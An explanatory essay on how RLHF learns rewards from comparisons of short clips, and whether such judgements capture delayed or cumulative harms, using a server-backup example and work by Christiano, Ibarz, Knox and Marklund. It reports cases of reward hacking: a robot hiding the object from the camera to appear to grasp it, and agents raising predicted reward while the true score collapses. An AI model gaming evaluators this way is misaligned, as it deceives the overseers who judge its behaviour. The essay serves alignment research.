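# Short clips and delayed harms: how far brief human judgements can capture the long-term consequences of an agent's behaviour

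## How comparisons of short clips train an agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two samples of what the system did and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways the program predicts people will prefer. The samples are usually short, such as a two-second video of a simulated robot, one reply from a chatbot, or a stretch of an agent's log. Short samples take little time to judge. But some harms come long after the sample has ended, and others build up from steps that are each acceptable, so people may never judge a sample that shows the harm.

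How serious this is depends on how training uses the judgements. In reinforcement learning, an agent is any program that acts. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward along a trajectory. This total usually includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now.

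Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these parts with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Turning the heater on in a cold room may earn no immediate reward. The reward comes some steps later, when the room has warmed up, and the learning algorithm has to credit it to the earlier action. Reinforcement learning is in large part meant to handle such delays.

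### The training loop of 2017

A thermostat's reward fits on one line. It is much less clear how to write one for a robot that should scramble an egg, an example from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their answer was to learn the reward from people's choices. They tried this on simulated robots and Atari video games, hiding the true score from the agent, and ran three processes side by side:

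1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces trajectories, while a standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of these trajectories and shows them to an evaluator. A clip (the paper's word is "segment") lasts between 1 and 2 seconds. The evaluator picks the better one, calls a tie, or gives up on the pair, in which case the system discards it.
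3. A neural network, the reward model, trains on all the choices collected so far, and its output supplies the predicted rewards for the agent.

Evaluators choose between whole clips rather than scoring single steps. The reward model scores each step, adds up the scores in each clip to get its partial return, and uses the difference between the two partial returns to predict which clip an evaluator will choose. If the partial returns are equal, it predicts an even chance. If one clip is ahead by 1 point, it predicts that evaluators will pick that clip about 73% of the time, and at 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the step scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. A clip's partial return includes nothing that happens after the clip ends.

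Most of the evaluators were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. They spent 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most games and beat ordinary reinforcement learning in one or two, but they never got past the first level of Q*bert.

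The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, a task with no reward function. Training it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, and that a reward function written by hand in two hours produced a less elegant flip.

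People saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, according to Christiano and colleagues. In the Atari experiments, for example, each pair contained two 25-step clips, so 5,500 pairs covered at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or a little over half a percent. For the rest, the reward model's scores took the place of human judgements.

### From video clips to chatbot replies

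Developers of language models adopted most of this loop. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI collected comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to train the language model on 31,000 prompts. By 2026 RLHF is only one of several training stages, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check, but Lambert still describes the comparison stage in much the same terms.

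In the usual set-up for language models, a run is now only one step long. The situation is a prompt drawn from a dataset, and the action is the entire reply, which does not determine the next prompt. The clip is therefore the whole trajectory, and the reply gets a single number as its reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts this with robotics and games, where the reward of a trajectory is a sum over its steps and training can spread credit among them.

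This simplification does no harm if an action has no effect on the situation that follows, the condition stated in *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025). That is nearly true for a single factual question, but in a conversation, what the chatbot writes now shapes what the user does and asks next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) object on these grounds in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Systems such as ChatGPT hold conversations of many turns, yet they are trained as if each turn were the last, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this "an unexplained decision", though they grant that the results are remarkably good.

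The literature gives the discount factor for chatbots as 1 in some places and 0 in others, and both are right because they apply to different steps. Lambert gives 1 for the steps between tokens (the word fragments a model writes one by one) within a single reply, all of which share in the reply's reward. Knox and colleagues give 0 for the step from one turn of the conversation to the next.

There are exceptions to the one-step treatment. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) scores stretches of text within a reply and reports better training than with one score per reply, but these scores still don't cover what happens after the reply. Developers can also model a conversation as a sequence of steps, but Lambert notes in his chapter on preference data that people normally give a preference only on the response to the final prompt.

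### Why short clips might be enough

A two-second clip cannot show both a mistake and a consequence that comes a minute later. The argument for short clips is that people only need to score individual moments, because the learning algorithm adds up the scores over the whole run and so links causes to their effects, as in the thermostat example.

Suppose an agent looks after a server in runs of 50 steps. At step 5 it can delete the backups, which frees disk space and gains 2 points. At step 40 a disk fails. If the agent has deleted the backups, it can't recover the data and loses 20 points. Otherwise it restores the data and loses nothing. All other steps score 0.

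Suppose evaluators see five-step clips. No clip can show both the deletion and the disk failure, because that would take 36 steps. One evaluator likes seeing free space appear, and another dislikes seeing data vanish. Neither has to know that the two events are connected. If the reward model assigns +2 to the first event and −20 to the second, a run with the deletion totals −18 and a run without it totals 0. Over many runs, the algorithm makes deletion less likely.

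The designer's choice of discount factor also affects whether the agent's return favours deleting the backups. At 0.99, the value used in the 2017 Atari experiments, a loss of 20 points that comes 35 steps later counts as about 14 points at the moment of deletion. At 0.9 it counts as half a point, and deleting the backups gives the agent a higher discounted return than keeping them.

There is some direct evidence that rewards learned from short clips add up to accurate totals over longer stretches. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained reward models on comparisons of 1.7-second clips (25 steps), then summed the predicted rewards over 1,000 steps. When the comparisons came from a program with access to the true game score, the totals generally tracked that score well, and better over 1,000 steps than over 25. In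 Q*bert, human evaluators missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but this made little difference over 1,000 steps. With human comparisons, however, the totals failed to track the true score in three of the nine games: Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

### What the argument needs

The argument holds only if four things are true of the bad outcome:

1. It falls inside the recorded run.
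2. It appears in some clip that an evaluator judges.
3. The evaluator recognises it as bad.
4. A sum of step scores can express how bad it is.

A harmful consequence must appear in a judged clip, and people see under 1% of the agent's behaviour. This requirement is easier to meet than that figure suggests if evaluators keep judging while the agent trains, because the consequence appears in more clips as the agent does the harmful thing more often. Suppose the server agent deletes the backups in one run out of a hundred. Among 2,000 random five-step clips, about two will show the resulting data loss. If the agent then starts deleting the backups in every run, because the reward model has so far learned only about the gain, more than 200 clips will show the loss.

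Both Atari studies show what can happen without continued human feedback. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. They found no lasting case of this when evaluators kept giving feedback during training. However, the consequences of an agent's behaviour in a game appear within the session, whereas a loss that first appears after deployment comes too late to be corrected this way.

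Evaluators can misjudge behaviour that is visible in a clip. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators also cannot judge what a clip does not show. The standard reward for the simulated robots includes a penalty for large forces in the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. They may also value something other than the task's goal. The reward models for Pong and Breakout went wrong because human evaluators gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points.

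The last requirement, that a sum of step scores can express the harm, is the least obvious. A comparison shows which clip is better but gives little information about how much better it is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. In the server example, evaluators will prefer freed space to an uneventful clip, and an uneventful clip to lost data. Scores of +2, 0 and −20 fit those choices, but so do +2, 0 and −1. With the second set, the agent still deletes the backups, because the scores for freeing space and losing data add up to +1. To get the relative sizes right, the training data need clips that contain both gains and losses, such as one with a data loss and several gains.

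Something close to this happened in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to come up for air. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to resurface. In one set-up the agent scored about 500, while an agent trained on the true reward, which had the advantage of seeing that reward at every step, scored 12,400. The comparisons behind the lower score came from a program that knew the game score, so human error does not explain the failure. The researchers had hidden the end of the game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, and the agent gained more from the extra time spent shooting enemies than it lost to the penalty. They also attribute the failure to the comparisons, which did not convey how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting.

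Harms that accumulate are also difficult to capture. The Atari reward models took four consecutive frames as input. Suppose fifty small disclosures of private data are each harmless but serious together. A model that receives only the latest moment cannot score the fiftieth disclosure differently from the first. Christiano and colleagues mention a remedy in a footnote, a reward model that takes the whole sequence of observations as input, but they did not need it for their games.

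The remaining requirement is that the outcome fall inside the recorded run. Suppose someone cuts off the server agent's runs at step 30, to save computing time or because the logs end there.

| | Full run, 50 steps | Run cut off at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the backups | 2 − 20 = −18 | +2 |
| Agent keeps the backups | 0 | 0 |

The order reverses because the recording ends at step 30 and the disk still fails at step 40, so no clip can show the loss and no sum can include it. More comparisons would not help, and even a perfect reward model would correctly score the 30 steps as harmless. A chatbot reply treated as a complete run is an extreme case, with the recording cut after step 1.

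Step 5 is the only remaining chance to catch the harm. An evaluator who knows what backups are for could mark the deletion down before anything has gone wrong. The contractors who judged the simulated robots in 2017 were told not to judge this way: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

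## What a comparison of two clips says about later steps

An evaluator who marks down the deletion of the backups at step 5 is judging where the run is heading. One who follows the 2017 instruction will probably prefer the deletion. The data record only which clip the evaluator picked, so the designer has to assume how people choose. This assumption is called a preference model, a formula for the probability that an evaluator picks one clip over another. If people choose in some other way, the reward model's step scores may not mean what the designer thinks.

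### Three models of a choice

The three models below each give a clip a score, and they all turn the difference between two scores into a probability by the same rule:

P(evaluator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of 1 point therefore still gives 73%. The models differ in what goes into the score. In the table, R is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. V\*(start) and V\*(end) are the total rewards still to come from the clip's first and last situations if the agent acts as well as possible from there. V(end), without the star, is what the evaluator believes is still to come after the clip, and this belief may be mistaken.

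| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | R |
| Regret | R + V\*(end) − V\*(start) |
| Bootstrapped return | R + V(end) |

Christiano and colleagues used the partial-return model. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from clip comparisons without a reward model, still describes it as the assumption behind most work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Regret is the value a clip loses compared with the best possible behaviour from the same start, V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end)), and the table's score is the negative of the regret. The bootstrapped return comes from Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). It leaves out V\*(start) and replaces V\*(end) with the value the evaluator believes the end state has.

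Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. One clip shows the car heading for the wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but ends up with only a scrape. Suppose a crash scores −10 points and a scrape −1, and the evaluator's beliefs are correct.

| Clip | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
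|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the crash | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Escape with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The escape has a regret of 0 because even the best driver could not have avoided the scrape from that starting point. The partial-return model predicts that in 73% of comparisons, evaluators will pick the car that is about to crash. The regret model predicts that they will do so in about one in 22,000 comparisons, and the bootstrapped-return model in about one in 8,000.

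This example does not separate regret from bootstrapped return, but a small change to it does. Suppose a car on an open road swerves into the wall for no reason and scrapes it. Its partial return and bootstrapped return are both −1, as for the escape, but its regret is 1 because the driver could have stayed on the road. The regret model predicts that 73% of evaluators prefer the escape, while the other two models predict an even split.

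The regret formula above assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues compare the total reward expected from each action with that expected from the best action available at that moment, which removes the effect of luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win gives a high partial return, but it still adds to regret if tickets lose money on average. An action's advantage is its expected total minus that of the best action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. The regret of a clip is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed.

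The server example shows why regret matters for delayed harm. The next table gives undiscounted scores for four five-step clips, assuming the evaluator knows that the disk will fail at step 40.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the backups | +2 | 18 | −18 |
| Nothing happens, backups already gone | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Disk fails, backups gone | −20 | 0 | −20 |
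| Nothing happens, backups in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regret model assigns all of the harm to the clip in which the agent causes it. The clip with the disk failure has no regret, because by then the agent can do nothing about it. If people judge by regret and know what lies ahead, their judgement of a five-step clip can reflect a loss 35 steps later, even if nobody sees it. Under the partial-return model, evaluators prefer the clip with the deletion to an uneventful one 88% of the time, and only comparisons involving clips from around step 40 reflect the harm.

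The choice of model matters less for some kinds of comparison. If both clips begin in the same situation, the starting value cancels out, and an evaluator with correct beliefs makes the same choices under regret as under bootstrapped return. If both clips also run to the end of the task, and outcomes don't depend on chance, all three models agree because no later reward remains. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) sets out this special case for regret and partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on it by having simulated evaluators compare whole trajectories by their total reward. This makes it harder to work out which step deserves the credit, but avoids assuming that people judge clips by partial return.

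### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

Suppose that evaluators follow one of these models exactly and compare every possible pair of clips any number of times. Knox and colleagues call a model identifiable if such data are always enough to recover a reward function and discount factor with the same optimal policies as the evaluators' own. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof uses the fact that clips of optimal behaviour have a regret of 0 and all other clips have more. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and together they show the best action in every situation.

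A gamble is one case in which the partial-return model fails this test. Suppose the agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins something the other half. On average, gambling gains half a point if the win is worth 11 and loses half a point if it is worth 9. An evaluator who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss in both cases, so these comparisons can't show whether the agent should gamble, however many are collected. An evaluator who judges by regret ranks both gambling clips above the safe one if the win is worth 11, even the clip in which the agent lost, and ranks both below it if the win is worth 9.

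Ibarz and colleagues met this problem in Atari games, where choices did not convey how much better one clip was than another. The proof assumes that evaluators never make mistakes. If they make mistakes at exactly the rate the formula implies, the mistakes contain the missing information. At that rate, evaluators would pick the safe action over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on a specific pattern of error "an undesirable crutch", and it is hard to believe that people's errors are so regular. Bootstrapped return has the same weakness in this gamble, because nothing follows the win or the loss. Marklund and Van Roy answer that a long clip can contain many wins and losses in different proportions, so comparing long clips serves the same purpose as comparing gambles.

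A second counterexample involves no chance and bears directly on cumulative harm. Suppose an agent can finish a job in one step that loses 10 points, or in two steps that each lose the same smaller amount. The slow route is better if each step loses 4 points (8 in total) and worse if each loses 6 (12 in total). Evaluators who compare one-step clips prefer the slow route's step in both cases, because it loses fewer than 10 points, so their choices don't show which route is better. Longer clips don't solve this problem in general. For any fixed clip length, Knox and colleagues construct a task in which the slow route is one step longer than the clip and error-free evaluators make the same choices whether that route is better or worse.

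Even if people err just as the formula assumes, we cannot tell from their choices between equally long clips whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. The constant raises both clips' partial returns by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. This does no harm if all runs have the same length, but the constant can reverse the task if the agent can end a run early. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step for as long as it stays away, so it will never arrive. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, commonly force all runs to have the same length.

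The server agent's runs always last 50 steps, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would not affect its behaviour. But an agent that decides when a job is finished might stop too soon or never stop, depending on the constant, which the data do not determine. One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. The two clips in a pair can then contain different numbers of active steps, so a constant added to those steps no longer cancels out.

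The last gap concerns the discount factor. With discounting, a clip's partial return is its first reward, plus the second times the discount factor, plus the third times the discount factor squared, and so on. A one-step clip, such as a single chatbot reply, has only a first reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect the comparison. Comparisons of single replies, read as comparisons of partial returns, therefore contain no information about how much weight people would give to later turns, and the designer has to choose the discount factor some other way.

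In the server example, the discount factor γ determines whether the agent deletes the backups, even if the reward model has learned the correct scores from one-step clips. Discounted to step 5, deletion is worth 2 − 20 × γ³⁵.

| Discount factor | Worth of deleting the backups |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.5 |
| 0.936 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | −12.1 |

The designer could not tell from these comparisons whether the evaluators' discount factor is above or below 0.936, but could tell if the evaluators compared by regret. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99, deleting the backups is a mistake with a regret of 12.1, while for someone with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping them is a mistake with a regret of 1.5. A single error-free comparison of the two actions by regret would therefore be enough.

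Knox and colleagues cite research in psychology and economics showing that people typically don't discount rewards by a constant factor per step. A popular alternative model is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of fixing a discount factor below 1 when inferring rewards from people's choices, though they call this advice speculative.

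### How people chose on a small map

These results concern what could be learned from people who followed a model exactly. To find out which model best matches real choices, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the driving of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the run. Each move loses 1 point, or 2 on brick. Some squares also have a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that takes 1 away.

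Participants first learned all this in detail. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars, and participants drove the van on practice maps and then twice on the actual map. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for at least once preferring a clip with a sheep collision to one without. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

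The researchers used each model's loss to measure how well it predicted these preferences. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made.

| Model | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Even chance for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts well. A loss of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get by giving each choice people made a probability of 56%, and 0.62 corresponds to about 54%. The losses are high partly because many pairs were close and people could also answer that two clips were equally good.

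The researchers also fitted a model with separate weights for the value at the start, the partial return and the value at the end, scaled so that partial return had a weight of 1. The end value had a weight of 0.94, so people cared about where the van was heading almost as much as about what it had earned in the clip. The start value had a weight of −0.53, about halfway between the −1 implied by the regret model and the 0 implied by the bootstrapped return. The fitted model's loss was 0.55.

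The regret model, which described people's preferences better, also led to better driving, but mainly when data were scarce. With fewer than about 100 preferences, reward functions fitted under it produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always produced near-optimal driving. The partial-return model reached that level only after the researchers collected extra pairs specifically to improve it, including clips that ended at different times. With the first batch of preferences alone, it produced driving worse than random moves. The researchers also ran simulations on 100 random maps, in which each model learned from preferences generated by its own rule, and repeated them with clips of other lengths. With 3,000 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour on 96 maps and the partial-return model on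 91.

These results show that people who know where a clip is leading take it into account. They are much weaker evidence that people know this without being taught. The participants knew how much every event was worth, had driven on the map, and could see all of it on one screen. The researchers also dropped nearly two thirds of participants, largely for not understanding the task. Someone reading five steps of a server log has no such preparation, and Knox and colleagues say that the regret model will fit less well where people have less expertise. The study also could not test whether people forgive bad luck, because chance played no role in the task.

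Instructions probably matter too. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the rating interface can influence which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* takes up this idea. But instructions may not entirely stop raters from looking ahead. Marklund and Van Roy note that the reward functions learned in the 2017 experiments reflected anticipated rewards, even though Christiano and colleagues fitted them as if people judged only what happened in the clip.

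### When the evaluator's forecast is wrong

Foresight helps only if it is accurate. Suppose an evaluator agrees with the scores in the server example but isn't sure that the disk will fail. Without discounting, the evaluator values deletion at 2 − 20p, where p is the probability they assign to failure, so anyone who puts p below 10% will prefer deletion to an uneventful clip. At 5%, the value is +1, and the evaluator picks deletion 73% of the time. The disk fails in every run in this example, so the correct value is −18.

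Judging by regret can make such an error worse. An evaluator who judges only outcomes will at least mark down the clip in which the data disappear. But one who judges decisions, and who thought the failure unlikely, will see a reasonable decision at step 5 and bad luck at step 40, so they will mark down neither clip and their judgements will not record the harm.

Evaluators also have to forecast what the agent itself will do next. Under the regret model, they expect optimal behaviour after the clip. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) object that real agents often behave less than optimally. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If evaluators prefer it because they assume perfect driving, and training then produces an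 imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge.

Something similar could happen on the server. Suppose the agent can make new backups before step 40 but loses 1 point for doing so. An evaluator who expects the agent to make them will score the deletion at 2 − 1 = +1 and prefer it. If the agent never makes them, the run ends at −18.

Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal values in the regret formula with values under the behaviour that the evaluator expects. In their study, priming people with different ideas of the agent's abilities caused a statistically significant change in their preferences. In simulations, evaluators who assumed an optimal agent often produced worse policies than evaluators whose expectations were closer to what the agent could achieve after training. Evaluators should therefore have the trained agent in mind, which is difficult because they make the comparisons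 before anyone has seen it.

Marklund and Van Roy try to keep an evaluator's wrong beliefs from distorting the learned rewards by learning the beliefs separately. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid, and the evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. The evaluator therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. If a learning system fits the regret model with a correct description of the grid, which does not wrap around, it can only infer that the evaluator wants the robot on the left. A system that fits the bootstrapped return learns one function for rewards and another for believed values, so it can attribute the mistake to the believed values and still learn that the evaluator wants the treasure.

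They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid with two simulated evaluators who had the same goal, one of whom believed in the wrap-around. From comparisons of short clips, the system recovered the same reward function for both. But it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the reward function covers only 25 squares. Learning was slower when the believed values were larger, as one would expect when most of the stakes come after the clip. It was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the believed value then cancels out.

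The theory behind the method also assumes that the evaluator expects any clip to affect the future only temporarily. This is natural for a robot wandering around a grid, but doubtful for harms that cannot be undone, such as the permanent loss of data.

### Fitting foresight as if it were reward

Most systems fit the partial-return model regardless of how their evaluators choose between clips. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues show that if people choose by regret, the step scores approximate advantages. In the server example, the reward model then learns −18 for the deletion and 0 for everything else, including the data loss.

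Mistakenly using these numbers as rewards may do no harm. If the best action in every situation scores exactly 0 and all others score less, then the highest total an agent can get from any point is 0, reached only by taking the best action every time. The best policy is therefore the same as under the true rewards. It is also the same for every discount factor, because a bad action lowers the agent's total immediately. A server agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the backups, and so would one whose recorded runs stop at step 30.

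Interpreting the scores as advantages gives a better justification for training chatbots on single replies. If the scores are advantages, the evaluator has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so a discount factor of 0 between turns loses nothing. Knox and colleagues prefer this interpretation and think it may explain why the method works so well. But it assumes that evaluators can tell from one reply how a conversation will go, and the evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task in which they judged a delivery van's movements on a map they had studied.

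The argument also holds only if the best action scores 0, and learned scores only come close to this. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score, so the scores may all be slightly too high or too low. If they are too high, an agent may be able to go round in a circle, gaining points each time, and never finish. If they are too low, it loses points on every circle and will end the run even in a task where it should carry on.

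Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids, using simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each situation. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best available circle's total score correctly predicted which would do better. When the clips included steps after the end of a run, the best scores moved closer to 0 but did not reach it.

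Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, find a more worrying result when evaluators choose by bootstrapped return. They study comparisons between single steps from the same situation, and their reward model scores only the situations the agent passes through. Fitting the partial-return model to these choices makes the learned reward of each situation equal to its value, apart from a constant. The agent is then rewarded for being in a promising situation even if no good outcome follows.

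Marklund and colleagues give an example with three situations. From a common state with a reward of zero, the agent can work its way to a halfway stage, where it loses 1 point per step, and from there to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent spends about 100 steps in the common state each time. An agent that goes for the goal whenever it can then earns an average of about 1 point per step. If the reward model gives the halfway stage 5 points, the agent gets a higher learned score by staying there forever, at 5 points per step. By the true rewards it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward can have this effect, provided that the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. A maintenance agent that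 earned points for having a repair almost done would have a similar reason never to finish it.

This case differs from the harmless one in whether the starting position is taken into account. Advantage measures change, so an agent rewarded for it loses points if it stays in a promising position without making progress. If the agent is rewarded for value instead, it can collect the value of that position again at every step. It therefore matters whether people allow for where a clip starts, and participants in the delivery study made about half the full allowance. When both clips start in the same situation, people's choices can't show whether they made any allowance, so the form of the reward model determines whether the learned reward includes one.

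Marklund and Van Roy compare all the combinations, assuming unlimited data and a learning system that has an accurate model of the environment. The table shows, for each combination, whether the learned reward function is guaranteed to match the evaluator's goals.

| How evaluators choose | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | no | yes |
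| By regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| By regret, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return, with correct or wrong beliefs | no | no | yes |

Another drawback of fitting the partial-return model to choices made by bootstrapped return is that the result depends on which pairs people see. Suppose action X earns 0 points and leads somewhere the evaluator likes, and action Y earns half a point and leads somewhere the evaluator dislikes. If this pair comes up often enough, the reward model will score X above Y even when both lead to the same place. A designer who selects the clips therefore also influences the reward model's estimate of what people want.

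In theory, the bootstrapped return is the safest model to fit, since it fails only when people choose by regret with wrong beliefs. But it separates goals from beliefs, which is a problem when harm comes after the recording ends. If the server agent's runs stop at step 30, the evaluator's belief about the disk is the only information anyone has about the coming loss. Fitting the bootstrapped return puts that information into the believed values, so a designer who then trains the agent on the rewards alone discards it. The agent would gain 2 points for deleting the backups and lose nothing. To keep the information, the designer would have to add the believed value of the last situation to each run's total, and the agent would again depend on the evaluator's forecast being right.

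## Choosing how long a clip should be

A longer clip leaves less for the evaluator to forecast. Someone who reads the server log from step 5 to step 40 sees the agent delete the backups and later sees the data disappear, so they don't have to estimate how likely a disk is to fail. But longer clips take longer to judge. Suppose an evaluator needs 2 seconds to read one step of the log. A pair of five-step clips then takes 20 seconds, which allows 180 comparisons an hour. The evaluator can make only 25 comparisons an hour with 36-step clips, and 18 with whole runs.

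### Single frames and judging time

Christiano and colleagues tested the shortest possible clip, a single frame, on their simulated robots. With the same number of comparisons, the agents did much worse than with longer clips, and the researchers judged that matching the longer clips' results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program with access to the true reward made the choices in this test, so the poor result can't be due to confused evaluators. A single frame shows very little behaviour. Comparing two frames covers only two steps, while comparing two of the normal 1.5-second clips, which lasted 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, covers 30 to 120.

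Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were generally significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, so the same footage helped more when cut into short clips, which yield more comparisons. Which measure matters more to a designer depends on what takes up evaluators' time. Evaluators needed a while to understand the situation in short clips, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers therefore tried to choose the shortest clip length at which judging time grew this way.

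Suppose evaluators take 4 seconds to judge a pair of clips, whether each clip lasts half a second or one second, and 2 seconds more for each additional second of clip length. Going from half a second to one second then doubles the footage without adding judging time. Beyond one second, extra footage takes longer to judge and each extra frame helps less, so the designer should pick clips of about one second.

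Comparing whole runs takes a lot of human time for the same reason. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, and on much more complex tasks.

However, this rule is based only on using an evaluator's time efficiently, not on when consequences appear. That is reasonable for a running robot, which visibly moves forward or falls over within a second or two, but less reasonable even for some games. Christiano and colleagues suggest that agents got stuck on the first level of Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, because short clips of the game "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate". They did not test longer Q*bert clips, so this is a guess, but it fits the later finding by Ibarz and colleagues that evaluators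 missed fine distinctions in the game.

### Clips too alike to tell apart

Another problem with comparing short clips is that often nothing happens in either one. In Atari games with rare rewards, both clips fairly often scored zero, and the program standing in for human evaluators then declared a tie. A tie shows that the two clips are worth about the same, but a reward model can't learn what matters from ties alone. According to Christiano and colleagues, ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips rather than single moments.

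Very long clips can also be too alike. Suppose the server agent deletes the backups in every run, and evaluators judge only what happens inside a clip. If the designer draws both clips in each pair at random from these runs, the share of ties depends on clip length as follows.

| Clip length | Pairs that tie |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 92% |
| 5 steps | 64% |
| 20 steps | 39% |
| 36 steps | 52% |
| 50 steps (whole run) | 100% |

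Two short clips tie mostly because both are uneventful, while two long clips tie mostly because both contain the same events. Every whole run totals −18, so the reward model learns nothing from comparisons of whole runs until the agent sometimes keeps the backups. If the agent keeps them in half of its runs, then half of the pairs will compare a run with the deletion to a run without it, and evaluators will be able to choose easily.

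A designer can also select informative pairs of clips instead of drawing them at random. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed evaluators the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this made performance worse. It could also miss delayed harms. If all three models have learned that freeing disk space is good, and none has learned anything about data loss, their predictions about the deletion will be similar, and the system will not prioritise showing it to evaluators.

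### How many judgements to ask for in one run

When evaluators watch a whole run, the designer can ask for a single verdict at the end or stop the recording at intervals and ask for several. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied how the number of verdicts affects learning. They divided each run into clips of equal length and assumed that an evaluator gives every clip either a thumbs up or down or a numerical score. They asked how much less reward an agent earns while learning than one that acts optimally from the start.

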